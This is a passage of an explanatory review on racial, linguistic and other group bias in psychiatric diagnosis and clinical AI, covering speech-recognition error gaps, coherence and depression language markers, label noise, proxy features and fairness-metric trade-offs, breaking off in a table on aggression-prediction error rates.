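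Without the 1973 study, the random-effects estimate rises to 0.69 (0.23 to 1.16). Erkoreka and colleagues looked for a flaw that might explain that study's result. Two of the patients, though native Spanish speakers, had scored better on an English vocabulary test than on a Spanish one, but removing them barely changed the result. The only study that randomly assigned patients to an interview language found more symptoms in the mother tongue, by 1.18 standard deviations. Patients probably do show more symptoms in their first language, but the evidence is limited and covers only Spanish, Afrikaans and English.

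The conflicting results could both be right. Most of the studies used the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which combines what patients report, such as hearing voices, with what the clinician sees, such as emotional withdrawal. A patient with limited English may say less about the voices, which lowers the total, and seem more withdrawn, which raises it. Most of the studies did not control for fluency, so they can't separate these effects. The ratings also can't show which interview was more accurate, since a higher rating may reflect a better or worse assessment.

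### Interpreters

Many patients share no language with their clinician. *Falling on deaf ears*, a British article on interpreters, links language barriers to misdiagnosis and to patients withholding information that carries a stigma. The usual recommendation is a trained interpreter, but often none is available. *‘The doctor doesn’t understand Xhosa and the service user doesn’t understand English’* describes psychiatric services in South Africa where security guards interpret, and notes that most countries have no legal standard for who counts as a qualified interpreter. Underuse of interpreters may also contribute to the triage errors among Spanish-speaking families.

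The clinicians in Qatar quoted in *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers* worried most about assessing suicide risk. Some untrained interpreters summarize instead of translating everything, so "I wouldn't mind if I didn't wake up" might reach the clinician as "he is very sad". One psychologist said that poor interpreting had hidden such details "many times". Patients can also miss information. *Is Primary Care Patient Experience Associated with Provider-Patient Language Concordance*, a review of general medical care, cites three studies in which untrained interpreters often left out some of what the provider had said.

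These studies explain how interpreters lose information, but they don't measure how often this changes a diagnosis. *Screening for Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms in Young Refugees* is more reassuring. It compared trauma questionnaires that young refugees in Germany completed with and without an interpreter, and found that answers were slightly more consistent in the group that had an interpreter. But clinicians chose who got an interpreter, so the two groups differed from the start. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since an interpreter who softened every question would get consistent answers that understated the trauma.

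Preparing interpreters better may help. In *Forensic psychiatric care professionals’ experiences of communicating with foreign patients*, staff who treat offenders with mental illness reported mixed experiences with interpreters and preferred to have them in the room. The study recommends that the interpreter meet the therapist beforehand to learn about the diagnosis and treatment plan.

### From sound to transcript

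Software that assesses recorded speech usually works in stages. A speech recognizer turns the sound into text. A second program then calculates features of the text, such as sentence length or how often the speaker says "I", and a model combines the features into a score. An error at one stage carries over into the next.

Language also affects tools that measure the sound of speech rather than a transcript. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites research that linked slower speech to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. But measures of pitch variation are likely to fail in tonal languages such as Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words and speakers have less freedom to vary it.

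Researchers measure the accuracy of a transcript with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a speaker says "They walking too fast" and the recognizer writes "They were walking to fast". It added one word and substituted another, so the error rate is 2 errors for 4 spoken words, or 50%.

The speaker in this example is using African American English, a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and can shorten groups of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes". Many Black Americans use the dialect only sometimes or not at all.

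In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognizers on Black and white speakers and found nearly twice as many errors for the Black speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came from differences in pronunciation, not just from unfamiliar words or grammar. Three later studies made similar comparisons. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems as they were in 2022. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) used conversations between nurses and patients at home. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts.

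| Study and system | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five commercial systems | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four commercial systems | 20% | 15% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, Amazon's general service (median) | 50% | 33% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |

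The figures come from different kinds of speech, so they do not show a trend. Scott and colleagues had only four speakers per group, reading word lists. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports the worst figures, which come from home-care speech, the closest of these to a clinical interview. In the most recent tests, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. The gap between Black and white speakers was clear in all except Whisper-large-v3. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors for Black speakers, but still three times as many as for white speakers.

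Ginjala and colleagues grouped speakers by ethnicity, not dialect, and had them read prompts aloud, so the speakers did not use their own grammar. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran 10,036 utterances of conversational African American English from 223 speakers through five speech recognizers. All the speakers were African American, so the study cannot measure a gap between dialects, but it does show how individual features of African American English affect the transcript.

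A missing "is" or "are" raised the transcription error rate of the whole utterance, while a reduced consonant group mostly affected the word it was in. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each dialect feature did not consistently shrink. Even one wrong word can matter in psychiatry, because the timing of symptoms can determine whether a patient is diagnosed with schizophrenia or a mood disorder. If a patient pronounces "missed" as "miss", the transcript may present an earlier experience as a current one.

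Recognizers also make more errors with people who speak English as a second language. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it clearly narrowed over time in only two of the eight datasets. These comparisons show the worst cases by design, but they suggest that newer recognizers are not reliably closing the gap.

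Speech recognizers sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. Ginjala and colleagues give several examples, including one in which Whisper-large-v3 transcribed an Indian-accented speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". They also inserted silence into recordings. When the silence was a quarter as long as the original recording, the error rate of a smaller Whisper model more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. This could be a problem in psychiatry, where long pauses are a possible symptom. However, natural pauses may not have the same effect, and the Qwen models performed well despite the added silence.

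Speech recognition systems also make errors on short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If a patient answers "uh-uh" to a question about suicidal thoughts, the transcript may contain no answer.

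Many features stay similar despite such errors. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* calculated 25 speech measures from automatic and manual transcripts of the same recordings, in two samples. For 19 of the measures, the two versions correlated above 0.7 in both samples. One sample had two to two and a half times as many transcription errors as the other, a gap about as large as the racial difference that Koenecke found, and agreement was always lower in that sample. Agreement was lowest for measures that depend on where sentences begin and end, which include the usual measures of coherence.

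### Coherence scores and sentence length

Coherence models are meant to detect disordered thought, in which a speaker drifts from one topic to another. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. A common version averages the word vectors in each sentence and compares each sentence's average with the next one's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The speaker's coherence score is the average similarity across all pairs of neighboring sentences. "I took the dog to the vet" followed by "The vet gave him a shot" should score higher than the same sentence followed by "My rent is due in March".

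Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021) tested 13 versions of this score in *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk*. They studied 77 people aged 16 to 30 in the Chicago area, 36 of whom had early signs that put them at high risk of psychosis. Each participant described four experiences, such as a challenge they had overcome. High-risk participants scored lower than healthy ones on three of the 13 versions, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

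More seriously, the scores did not measure what they were supposed to. In the version the researchers examined most closely, the scores had almost no correlation with interviewers' ratings of disorganized communication (−0.08), although with only 36 high-risk participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship. The scores correlated much more strongly with average sentence length (0.66).

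Averaging the word vectors probably explains this. Common words pull every sentence's vector in the same general direction, while the words specific to each sentence scatter it. In a longer sentence, more of the scatter cancels out. If sentences were random strings of *n* words, the expected similarity between two of them would be roughly *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* measures how scattered the word vectors are. Similarity therefore rises with length even when the sentences are meaningless. Hitczenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing every word with a random one. The healthy group still scored as more coherent because its sentences were slightly longer. The difference between groups with the real words was larger than in 96% of the random versions, so content probably mattered too.

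Black participants scored lower than white participants, whether or not they were at high risk. They also spoke in shorter sentences, averaging 26 words compared with 32 for white participants. When the researchers put race, sentence length and a reading-test score into one model, only sentence length was significant. Professionals had transcribed the recordings, so speech-recognition errors cannot explain the pattern. But transcribers have to decide where spoken sentences end, and one who starts a new sentence at every "and then" will lower the speaker's score.

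In an editorial the same year, *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology*, Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021) stated the finding more strongly, writing that the algorithms tended to rate Black participants without symptoms as having speech consistent with thought disorder. The study had only seven healthy Black participants, so this is a warning more than an established result. It is still worrying because clinicians already diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients, and a biased score would appear to confirm their judgment.

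*Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes one study in which automated speech measures differed by education, income and race, and another in which a measure of paranoia was more valid for women and white people. Newer language models that take context into account do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, the similarity of successive words, calculated with such a model, rose with coherence in English but fell with it in Chinese.

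### Depression in Facebook posts

Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-known signs of depression in language, and psychologists often interpret it as a sign of self-focus. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether this holds for both Black and white Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half white, who completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. The two groups were similar in age, and each was about three-quarters women.

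White users with more severe depression used "I" words more often. Black users' use of these words did not increase with severity, although they used them more often overall and varied about as much from person to person. The researchers also looked at 23 groups of negative words that were linked to depression in the full sample. Race changed the link for five of them, which were related to depression only in white users: feeling like an outsider, self-criticism, worthlessness, anxiety about not fitting in, and despair.

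The team then trained models on one group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores and tested them on both groups. One set of models used words, short phrases and topics, and the other used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Training posts and features | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
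|---|---:|---:|
| White users, words and topics | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users, words and topics | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White users, BERT | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black users, BERT | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, which is modest. At 0.13 they account for less than 2%. Training on Black users' posts did not improve the predictions for Black users. The model trained on those posts did better on white users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13), but with 434 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The larger difference, between 0.39 and 0.13, is unlikely to be chance.

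### Why retraining did not help

Training the models on Black users did not fix the problem, which suggests that learning from white users was not the only reason they failed. One possible explanation is that Black users' posts contain less information about depression. De Freitas (2024) argues in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that people who face prejudice may save talk of mental illness for private settings. He also points out that posts give little context and that BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, so a newer model might do better. Rai told Penn Today that stigma might keep signs of depression off social media, or that models might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts.

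The subject of a post may also matter. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* found signs of depression in young adults' accounts of negative experiences but not of positive ones. If depressed Black users post mostly about good news or other people, a model will find few signs of depression in their words, however many posts it is trained on. Their depression might also show in their tone of voice or speed of speech, which Rai and colleagues did not study.

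Errors in the label, the PHQ-9 score, may contribute to the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. Some PHQ-9 points may come from night work or missed meals instead of depression, and a person's posts about their feelings would not predict those points. But random error in a score multiplies its correlation with any other measure by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. For such error alone to lower the correlation from 0.39 to 0.13, the PHQ-9 would have to be only about a ninth as reliable in Black users as in white users. Allowing for chance in the lower correlation raises this to about a third at most. Even that is hard to reconcile with the studies that found the questionnaire works similarly in Black and white Americans.

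The weaker signal in public posts is therefore more likely to be the main cause, though the label may contribute. Researchers could test both explanations by giving the same users structured interviews and asking them for private messages or spoken accounts. If the models predicted interview diagnoses much better than PHQ-9 scores, the label would be the problem. If they worked on private messages but not on public posts, the problem would be the weaker signal in public posts.

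Retraining has worked better in speech recognition. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to pick out recordings in African American English and trained a recognizer further on them. This cut the gap in errors between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.9%, although errors on African American English fell by only 7.7%. A person who knows the dialect can transcribe such recordings correctly because the words are in the sound, but posts may not contain the information anyone would need to tell whether the writer is depressed.

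### What translation can and cannot fix

Translation can fix the problem of patients not understanding the questions. *Reported severity of psychotic, depressive and anxiety symptoms*, which produced Basque versions of the PHQ-9 and other scales, stresses that the wording must also suit the local culture. Each translated questionnaire then needs its own test of measurement invariance.

Translation is less useful when the clinician is assessing how a person speaks. An interpreter who turns a rambling answer into a clear sentence removes the sign of disordered thought the clinician was listening for. If the interpreter reproduces the confusion, the clinician cannot tell whether it came from the patient or the translation.

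Markers based on grammar may not carry over between languages. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear, which may be one reason why *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between first-person pronouns and depression in Korean patients. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* likewise found that these pronouns contributed little to detection, partly because depressed users often omitted the subject and partly because Chinese writers also use "I" to show empathy with the reader. Translating a Korean patient's words into English would add pronouns the patient never said, and an English-language model would then count them as a symptom.

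## How does a model learn bias from psychiatric records?

A model can learn bias from psychiatric records in four ways. The diagnoses it learns to predict may be wrong more often for one group than for another. Some people may be missing from the data. A feature, such as a past hospital stay, may mean different things in different groups. Earlier decisions, by clinicians or by software, may have shaped the records. Wrong diagnoses are the hardest of these to detect, because developers usually test a model against the same kind of records they trained it on.

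### Wrong labels

*Bias in medical AI* points out that a diagnosis in a clinical dataset is one care provider's subjective decision. Suppose that clinicians' mistakes depend only on a patient's group and on whether the patient truly has the illness. Sensitivity here describes the clinicians instead of a model, and their specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom they correctly leave undiagnosed. Every recorded diagnosis belongs either to an ill patient whom a clinician recognized or to someone else whom a clinician misdiagnosed, so:

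P(recorded) = sensitivity × P(true) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P(true))

Collecting the terms that contain P(true), the share of patients who are really ill, gives:

P(recorded) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × P(true) + (1 − specificity)

The table applies this to two groups of patients in which schizophrenia is equally common.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly have schizophrenia | 100 | 100 |
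| Clinicians' sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Clinicians' specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 18 | 90 |
| Recorded rate | 10.8% | 18% |
| Share of recorded cases that are true | 83% | 50% |

Clinicians wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in about 10% of the patients in group B who do not have it. Because there are nine patients without the illness for every one who has it, the group receives as many wrong diagnoses as correct ones. Although schizophrenia is equally common in the two groups, their recorded rates give an odds ratio of 1.8, not far below the average gap in diagnosis between Black and white Americans.

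The formula also holds for any set of patients who share the same features, so it gives the risk a model would learn for them. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get a prediction of 2.9% in group A and 10.8% in group B. At a true risk of 90%, the predictions would be almost the same, 81% and 82%. Wrong diagnoses therefore distort predictions most for people who are probably well.

Missed diagnoses have the opposite effect. If clinicians recognize 80% of depression in one group and 50% in another, and never diagnose it in someone who doesn't have it, the model would predict a risk of 72% in the first group and 45% in the second for patients whose true risk is 90%. It would underestimate risk by the largest amount for the patients at highest risk, who most need help.

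### Why testing against the same records finds nothing

A model that matched the records in the table would predict an average risk of 10.8% in group A and 18% in group B. An auditor who compared its predictions with the records would find that they matched, overall and at every level of risk, and would conclude that the model was perfectly calibrated in both groups. A model that predicted the true risk would fail the same audit, because it would predict an average of 10% in group B, where the records show 18%. The auditor would report that it underestimated illness in that group.

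Requiring equal error rates can make matters worse. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it flags 50% of recorded cases and 10% of other patients in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Half of the recorded cases in group B are not ill, so the model has to flag nearly everyone who is ill to reach 50%. If its flags depend only on group and true illness, it flags 91% of ill patients in group B and 58% in group A. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves more generally that a model can appear fair on such labels and still have unequal true error rates. The paper adds that the problem grows as the model gets better at predicting the faulty labels.

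In practice, clinicians' mistakes also depend on the patient's symptoms, since someone with both mood and psychotic symptoms is easier to misdiagnose. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) determined what an auditor can still conclude without assuming anything about which cases are mislabeled. They studied criminal risk scores, which developers test against arrests even though the scores are meant to predict who commits offenses.

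Their method also applies to missed depression. Suppose the records of 100 patients show 10 with depression, and a model flags 8 of those 10 and 10 other patients. Its sensitivity appears to be 80%. If another 5 patients have depression that nobody recorded, its true sensitivity could range from 53% (8 of 15), if it flagged none of those 5, to 87% (13 of 15), if it flagged them all. Narrowing this range requires information beyond the records.

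A developer who knew the clinicians' error rates could reverse the formula to recover the true rate of illness, but guessing those rates is risky. If the developer assumed a specificity of 95% in group B when it was really 90%, the corrected rate would be 15.3% instead of the true 10%.

### People missing from the data

Even with correct labels, a model can work badly for groups that are rare in its training data. Training usually minimizes total error, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose a dataset has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. One rule classifies 90% of group A and 60% of group B correctly, or 870 people in total. Another classifies 85% of each group correctly, or 850 people. The algorithm will choose the first rule, even though it works badly for group B. With 500 patients from each group, it would choose the second.

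Many studies of phone-based tools require participants to use their own phones. *Closing the Digital Divide in Interventions for Substance Use Disorder* (Hampton, Mugambi and colleagues, 2024) warns that this leaves out many of the people most at risk. In one study it cites, 53% of older homeless adults with a substance use disorder and a phone reported having had a phone stolen, and 32% had nowhere to charge one. A model may mistake gaps in the data caused by a flat battery for a sign of social withdrawal. Access also differs by sex. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 10% less likely than men to own a smartphone and 26% less likely to use the internet, according to *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020).

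Outcomes can be missing too, for instance when a patient relapses but cannot get an appointment. Missing group information limits what an audit can find. In the American community health records used in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026), sexual orientation was unknown for about half of the patients, so an auditor could not tell whether a model worked for gay and bisexual patients in that half.

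### Features that mean different things

The same feature can indicate different risks in different groups. Suppose that 60% of people in group A who have been detained in a psychiatric hospital have a psychotic disorder, compared with 40% in group B, because the police bring in people from group B with less serious problems. If the data include equal numbers of detained people from each group and the model has no other information, it will estimate a 50% risk for everyone who has been detained. That is too low for group A and too high for group B, even though every label is correct and both groups are well represented. Cirillo and colleagues call this aggregation bias.

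Sensors can cause a similar problem by measuring one group less accurately. Hampton and colleagues note that some devices measure heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, less accurately on some skin tones. If a model used this measure to detect stress, its output would depend partly on the wearer's skin tone.

The clinician who writes a psychiatric note may also make the diagnosis that a model is trained to predict. The model can then predict the diagnosis from the clinician's negative wording without learning anything about the patient. This effect was small in the emergency psychiatry data from Valentine and colleagues, where adding the share of negative sentences and its interactions raised the explained variation in diagnosis from 19% to 20%. But they also cite work in which measures of clinicians' attitudes improved predictions of readmission among patients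 with psychosis. Developers therefore have a reason to include such measures, but they can't judge from higher accuracy whether a clinician's opinion was justified.

### Feedback from past decisions

Past decisions affect which illnesses clinicians look for and find. Suppose a clinic divides 100 follow-up interviews a month between two equally ill groups in proportion to their past diagnoses. If the records contain 60 diagnoses in group A and 40 in group B, group A gets 60 of the interviews. If half the interviews in each group lead to a diagnosis, the clinic records 30 new cases in group A and 20 in group B. The ratio stays at 60 to 40 however much data the clinic collects this way.

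Clinicians can create such a cycle without any software. *Scaling injustice* (Akinlade, 2026) describes how it might affect people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in their memory. Clinicians who doubt these patients may write that they are inconsistent or "claim" to have symptoms. The next clinician reads the notes and starts with the same doubts. Akinlade reports that patients wait an average of 6 to 12 years for the right diagnosis, and argues that models trained on their records will learn the doubt too. The paper does not test this prediction on any model.

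A common safeguard is to accept a diagnosis as a label only if it appears in the records twice, but this gives less protection when the second diagnosis depends on the first. If two clinicians each misdiagnosed 10% of people without an illness, and did so independently, both would be wrong about only 1%. If the second clinician copied the first one's diagnosis, both would be wrong about 10%.

### Why deleting race is not enough

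Other information in a record can reveal a patient's race even after a developer deletes it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested this with nursing notes on nearly 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words such as "Black", "Caucasian" and "African-American", and in New York also neighborhoods and other obvious clues. Models could still predict the patient's race, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The researchers also gave redacted notes to 42 physicians, who could not predict the patient's race.

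Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others suggested differences in how nurses saw or described people. Mentions of bruising and redness predicted that a patient was white, perhaps because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. "Difficult" predicted that a patient was Black in Boston, and "demanding" did so in New York, though "difficult" sometimes referred to veins that were hard to find. In one test, adding a sentence that described a family as "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to white. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues found that models trained on the redacted notes repeated existing bias in treatment decisions.

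Even readings from monitors contain information about a patient's race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels to distinguish Black from white intensive care patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity, with an AUC of 0.74. The most useful measurement came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the skin to measure oxygen. In models without blood pressure, replacing the oximeter readings with measurements from an arterial line lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.60. Neither study used psychiatric patients, but psychiatric notes contain at least as much description of the person, and many wearables use similar light sensors.

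In the schizophrenia example, proxies can preserve part of the gap between the groups after race is deleted. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the remaining features let the model predict a patient's group correctly 80% of the time but provide no other information. The average prediction would be about 13.1% in group A and 15.7% in group B, so deleting race would have reduced the gap from 7.2 points to 2.6. If no proxies were left, everyone would get a prediction of 14.4%, which would still be too high for both groups because the wrong diagnoses would still be in the data. Reweighing the cases would not correct those diagnoses either.

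Removing a sensitive characteristic from a model can also widen a gap between groups. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, cite models that predicted which glaucoma patients would need surgery. The gap between men and women in predicted surgery was 0.134 when the models excluded sensitive characteristics such as sex, and 0.038 when they included them.

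### Cost as a proxy for need

Sometimes the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. The best evidence is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines a commercial algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients for a program of extra care if their scores were in the top 3%.

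The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

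Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table shows who was in the top 3% of predicted risk.

| Label | Share of the highest-risk group who were Black |
|---|---:|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Replacing cost with a combination of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The doctors who made the final enrollment decisions had corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

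Psychiatric data contain many similar proxies, such as the number of therapy sessions, prescriptions or hospital days. But a psychiatric version of this study would be harder. Obermeyer and colleagues could use blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which do not depend on a doctor's opinion, to confirm that Black patients were sicker. If psychiatric researchers replaced cost with the number of recorded diagnoses, they would bring back the problem of wrong labels.

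### Why fairness measures conflict

Even if every label is correct, a model usually cannot pass every fairness test. The next table shows a calibrated model in two groups of 100 patients. The clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk of 60%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with 60% risk | 40, of whom 24 are ill | 20, of whom 12 are ill |
| Patients with 10% risk | 60, of whom 6 are ill | 80, of whom 8 are ill |
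| Ill patients in the group | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 16 of 70 (23%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A risk of 60% means the same thing in both groups, but the model misses a larger share of ill patients in group 2 and falsely flags a larger share of healthy patients in group 1. Raising sensitivity in group 2 to 80% would still leave the false positive rates unequal. If 60% of flagged patients are ill in both groups, there are two false alarms for every three correct flags. In group 2, the model would then flag 16 ill patients and about 11 healthy ones, a false positive rate of 13%, compared with 23% in group 1.

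*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version of this result. It considers three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the illness is equally common in both groups, and it can come close only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The scores in the table fail the second condition, because ill patients average 50% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the same conflict for yes-or-no predictions and concludes that people have to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

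Label errors can make this conflict appear where none exists. In the schizophrenia example, the illness was equally common in both groups, so a model could in principle meet all three conditions. But the recorded rates were 10.8% and 18%, and an auditor who relied on them would think a trade-off was unavoidable. Fogliato and colleagues found something similar in criminal data. When they assumed that Black and white defendants really reoffended at the same rate, the gaps in error rates remained, and for most patterns of undetected offenses they grew.

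Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 fairness measures from 42 papers on clinical prediction. Of these measures, 48 use recorded outcomes to compare a model's performance across groups, which assumes those outcomes are an acceptable standard. The other 15 don't use the outcomes, and many of them compare how often the model flags each group. Even a perfect model would score poorly on those comparisons if one group really had more illness. Choosing between the two kinds of measure therefore requires judging whether the recorded difference between groups is real, which can't be determined from either kind.

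The review suggests that a measure that ignores the recorded outcomes might have exposed the bias in the cost algorithm earlier. But a simple comparison of selection rates would probably have made the algorithm seem to favor Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample but almost 18% of those it selected automatically. The bias became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues used separate health information to compare patients with the same score.

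Matos and colleagues advise against using equalized odds as a single measure, because it combines two kinds of error that are easier to interpret separately. The measures they recommend include net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by how much harm they do. If a clinic would accept four false alarms to find one ill patient, the model in the table has a net benefit of 24 − 16/4 = 20 per 100 patients in group 1 and 12 − 8/4 = 10 in group 2. Because fewer people in group 2 are ill, the lower figure does not by itself mean that the model treats them unfairly. Calculating net benefit also requires correct labels.

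### Choosing a better label

A developer who doubts the recorded diagnoses can have independent clinicians interview a random sample of patients again. In the schizophrenia example, interviewing 100 recorded cases from each group would show that about 83% of the diagnoses were right in one group and 50% in the other, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points or less. Missed cases take many more interviews to find, because only about 1% of the patients without a recorded diagnosis have schizophrenia, so 100 interviews with them would find one case on average. A structured interview can also repeat the original mistake, as it did with Black men in Cincinnati.

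Concealing a patient's race from raters can keep that knowledge from influencing their ratings. The physicians could not guess race from redacted notes, which suggests that concealment can work, at least for human readers. But raters see only what the first clinician asked and wrote down. If that clinician never asked a Black patient about periods of elevated mood, a rater cannot diagnose mania from the transcript.

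Labels based on self-report avoid the clinician's judgment and can change what a model learns. Tonge and Adams used the records of 644,387 American adults to train decision trees, which classify patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. They compared different labels for depression, some of which used the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire. Only 44.5% of patients with PHQ-9 scores of 26 or 27, the two highest possible, had a depression diagnosis in their records. Being white was among the five most important features when the label was a clinician's diagnosis, but not when it was a very high PHQ-9 score, alone or combined with a diagnosis. Clinicians may therefore record depression more readily in white patients. But 19% of patients had a diagnosis and only 1.3% had such a high score, so some of the change could come from comparing ordinary depression with extremely severe cases.

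The AUC was 0.63 for clinicians' diagnoses and 0.62 for the questionnaire, so accuracy would not have helped the researchers choose between the labels. Self-report has its own biases. Hunger or night work can raise a score, and *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* suggests that answering in front of relatives may lead to more missed cases among women from minority groups. Cirillo and colleagues warn that depression scales may favor symptoms that are more common in women. Self-report is less useful for psychosis and mania because some patients do not believe they are ill.

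Later functioning, such as whether a person can work, study or live independently two years on, may be closer to what patients care about. It also lets developers check whether a prediction was useful. But people can lose a job because of discrimination or a recession, and good treatment can prevent a decline that a model was right to predict. If a patient with bipolar disorder is misdiagnosed with schizophrenia and never gets lithium, poor functioning two years later can also look like evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

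Because each label fails in a different way, a developer can learn most from patients whose labels conflict. In Tonge and Adams' data, about 4,500 people scored near the maximum for depression but had no diagnosis of it. New interviews with a few hundred of them, chosen at random within each racial group, would show how often clinicians had missed depression and whether they missed it more often in some groups.

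## Do tested clinical, speech and smartphone models err more for some groups?

Most tested models make more errors for some groups than for others, but many of the reported gaps are based on only a few patients. The evidence is strongest for models that use health records. One wrongly predicted aggression more often for Black psychiatric inpatients than for white ones, and others missed far more suicides among Black outpatients. Most speech models have been tested on too few people to show much about differences between groups, and smartphone models predict depression little better than chance in large, mixed samples.

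### Predicted aggression on psychiatric wards

A false alarm about aggression can lead staff to restrain or sedate someone who would not have become aggressive. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* tested a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the records of 17,703 acute care patients at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto between 2016 and 2022. The analysis covered 42,719 observation days, and the model had an AUC of 0.812.

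That AUC is respectable, but only 764 patients (4.3%) had an incident. The published scores imply that the model detected about a third of incidents and that about five in six of its flags were false alarms. The error rates in the table are per day, not per patient.

| Group | Patients with a recorded incident | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 3.6% | 4.0% | 31% |
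| Black | 7.1% | 6.9% | 28% |
| Middle Eastern | 6.7% | 8.0% | 38% |
| Women | 3.3% | 4.3% | 34% |
| Men | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32% |
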